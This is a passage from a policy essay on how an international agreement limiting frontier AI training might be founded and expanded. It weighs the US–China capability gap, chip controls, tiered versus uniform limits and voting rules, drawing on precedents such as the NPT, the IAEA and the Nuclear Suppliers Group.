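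The gap between American and Chinese AI models may be larger than Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) suggest. A small difference in test scores can take months to close, and a model can lead on one kind of coding without leading overall. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did much worse at hacking, which matters more for security.

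Forecasts differ too. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese companies were gaining ground by using their chips more efficiently. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they might fall as much as nine months behind. Whichever is right, the US lead is much shorter than the time most agreements have taken to grow. The European Community waited fifteen years to admit its fourth large member, Britain. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

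These measurements fit MIRI's estimates that a halt by the United States alone might gain around six months, and a joint halt with China a couple of years. The estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the present frontier, and building something catastrophic could take much longer.

A halt might also change how fast the followers progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that Chinese companies owe part of their progress to American ones, because they use smuggled chips and train their models on the output of American models (distillation). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, although analysts quoted by Osmonbekov think it explains only part of their progress.

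Suppose a follower is seven months behind and half of its progress comes from American sources. If the United States stopped and cut off those sources, the follower would need fourteen months to catch up instead of seven. But cutting them off would be difficult, because the follower could keep distilling models that American companies had already released. This would help it reach the old frontier, but probably not go far beyond it.

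A shortage of chips would slow followers more reliably. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The best argument that founders have time is that states that control the supply of chips can keep outsiders behind for longer than the present gap suggests.

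Every year without an agreement nonetheless makes a later one harder to enforce. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, inspectors would face quarterly sales about sixteen times as large after three years. Training methods are also improving, and at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do more after three years than the sixteen H100s their draft exempts could do at the start.

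New competitors could also appear. The *Compute Forecast* from the forecasting project Europe 2031 projects that the capacity of Europe's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract developers. If a founder waited to admit these states until they were more willing, they might become able to compete before then.

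### One limit or several

A uniform limit on the size of training runs would affect states very differently. Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. A ban on very large training runs could therefore be a very deep commitment for the United States, but for most other states, such as Uruguay, it would prohibit something none of their companies does.

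Negotiators could instead write limits that bind only the capable states and offer the others access to AI or help using it. Gilligan's argument would then apply, and the founders would have little reason to delay admitting reluctant states. Aid might also attract members, as it seemed to do for the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues compared.

Whether this is safe depends on what would happen if one state had a looser limit than the rest. Suppose ten states each plan one dangerous AI project, and any project could cause a global disaster independently of the others. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster.

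| Risk from each project | All ten go ahead | Nine stop and one continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% |

If each project carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, getting nine states to stop achieves a lot, and it could be worth giving the tenth a looser limit to secure the agreement. That exception would defeat the treaty's purpose if each project were almost certain to end in disaster. Scher and colleagues hold something close to this second view about superintelligence, so they want one ceiling for everyone. People who worry more about ordinary accidents and misuse can be more flexible.

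A common ceiling still allows other differences. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council would pay for the treaty's regular budget. The technical staff could also permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A state with no large clusters would have almost nothing to inspect.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, shows how far such a bargain can spread. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the others gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could instead place the heaviest limits on the capable states, which the others should find easier to accept.

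Access can backfire, though. India, which had refused to join the NPT, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A country that receives AI chips to run hospitals could use them to train models, so offering access to computing in monitored data centres would be safer than handing over the chips.

### Who gets a vote

In the 1998 model, newcomers can vote to loosen the rules, but security agreements rarely allow this. Scher and colleagues note that Soviet and American negotiators left each side to implement and verify their missile treaties. The NPT can be amended only with the support of a majority of the parties, including all five recognized nuclear powers, and the parties have never adopted an amendment.

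The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to 3 in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. But that vote concerned one state's compliance and did not change how strict the general rules were.

If newcomers can't loosen the rules, as under MIRI's two-member council, the founders can admit them immediately without making the agreement shallower, which removes the main reason to start small and expand.

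But while a founders' veto would keep reluctant newcomers from weakening such a treaty, the two founders could still agree to weaken it themselves. Suppose they have ideal points of 30 and 50 and set the treaty level at 40, where lower numbers mean deeper cooperation. New leaders then take office in both countries, and the ideal points rise to 60 and 70. The founders can now agree to loosen the treaty to 60 or beyond, even if every other member objects.

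Negotiators could make the treaty harder to loosen than to tighten. The two founders might be able to lower the level by themselves but need the consent of two-thirds of all the members to raise it. In the example, the level would then stay at 40 as long as slightly more than a third of the members supported keeping it there.

The disadvantage is that both founders would know this before signing, and a government that doubts how dangerous AI is might refuse a limit it could not later undo. Finke expects members to raise the computing limit in steps as AI becomes safer, and ranks preserving their sovereignty above making the conditions for raising the limit easy to verify. A rule that made loosening too difficult could keep the limit in place after the danger had passed, or lead a founder to withdraw.

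Voting rights also affect which states join. A state without any large clusters gives up little by accepting rules it can't influence. France would give up more, since Europe 2031 forecasts that it will own 37 percent of Europe's AI computing power by 2031. That would be nearly 8 gigawatts, about four times what all of Europe will have at the end of 2026. Under MIRI's draft, France would have no vote on amendments and would have to give up its large clusters if it left. A French government would probably want a seat on the council before joining.

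### Whether outsiders would accept the rules

Even an effective founding group may face the objection that it has no right to make rules for everyone else. AI affects people in every country, but most governments have had little part in governing it. The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) likewise finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important efforts.

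The objection is practical as well as moral. Governments that reject the rules can refuse inspectors, host companies that want to avoid the limits, or join a rival organization. Finke concludes that if an agreement's members have no way to shut down each other's AI development, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a state's reputation suffers little when it breaks rules that most of the world considers unfair.

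It applies most strongly to MIRI's plan to act against outsiders, by force if necessary. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Scher and colleagues justify these measures by the danger to "all life on Earth". If they are right about the danger, waiting for universal consent would be reckless. But outsiders would have to trust the judgement of two powers that had been racing to build the technology and might be using safety as an excuse to stay ahead.

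Supporters of a small start can reply that states left out at first may join later. After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports of nuclear technology. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. Because the group decides by consensus, a state that had to live with its rules as an outsider could help write later ones after joining. Scher and colleagues also expect other powerful states to join their Executive Council. Until then, the Council could invite selected members to its debates and show them sensitive information.

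This reply works only if outsiders can rely on the promise. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China blocked it. In MIRI's draft, each new Council member would get a veto, so the United States and China would have a reason to keep delaying new admissions, just as the three founders never wanted to give the four candidates votes.

Members can share in decisions without having a veto. In 1965 the UN Security Council grew from eleven to fifteen members by adding elected seats, and the five permanent members kept their vetoes. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspired MIRI's Council, has 35 members and no vetoes. An AI council could add elected members who vote on budgets, inspections and the use of sanctions, while the founders keep control of the training limit. Many governments would still find this unequal, but they could see in advance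 what they would get and when.

### What each condition implies for design

| Condition in the 1998 model | How far it holds for frontier AI | What negotiators could do |
|---|---|---|
| The most willing states are the founders | Poorly, because they have little computing power | Start with the United States and China, and bring in the states that supply chips as early as possible |
| Willingness rises predictably | Poorly, because it can change within weeks | Prepare the text and the inspection methods now, ready for a moment when both are willing |
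| The founders have time to wait | For months, or a few years with control of chips | Open membership to everyone at once and track chips from the first day |
| Obligations are uniform | Only for a ceiling on the most dangerous training | Keep one ceiling, but vary fees, reporting and access to computing |
| New members can loosen the rules | Only if the treaty gives them that power | Require wide consent for loosening, and fix dates for adding elected council seats |

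Some of these measures conflict. Inviting everyone to the negotiations would make them more legitimate, but one of the two powers could change its mind before a hundred governments had agreed on a text. The founders could negotiate the ceiling alone and leave the rules on access and elected seats to a wider conference with a fixed deadline.

Countries that supply chips create a similar difficulty. Including them early would keep outsiders from catching up, but giving a third or fourth government a veto could delay the start. Taiwan also could not easily sign a treaty with China. Separate supply agreements could bring these countries in without giving them a veto over the training limit.

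Negotiators also have to decide what to do if only one of the two powers is willing. If only the United States were willing, it could limit its own companies for a few months, use its lead to improve safety, and offer to extend the limits if China joined. If only China were willing, its restraint would provide much less time, because the leading companies in the United States would still be racing each other.
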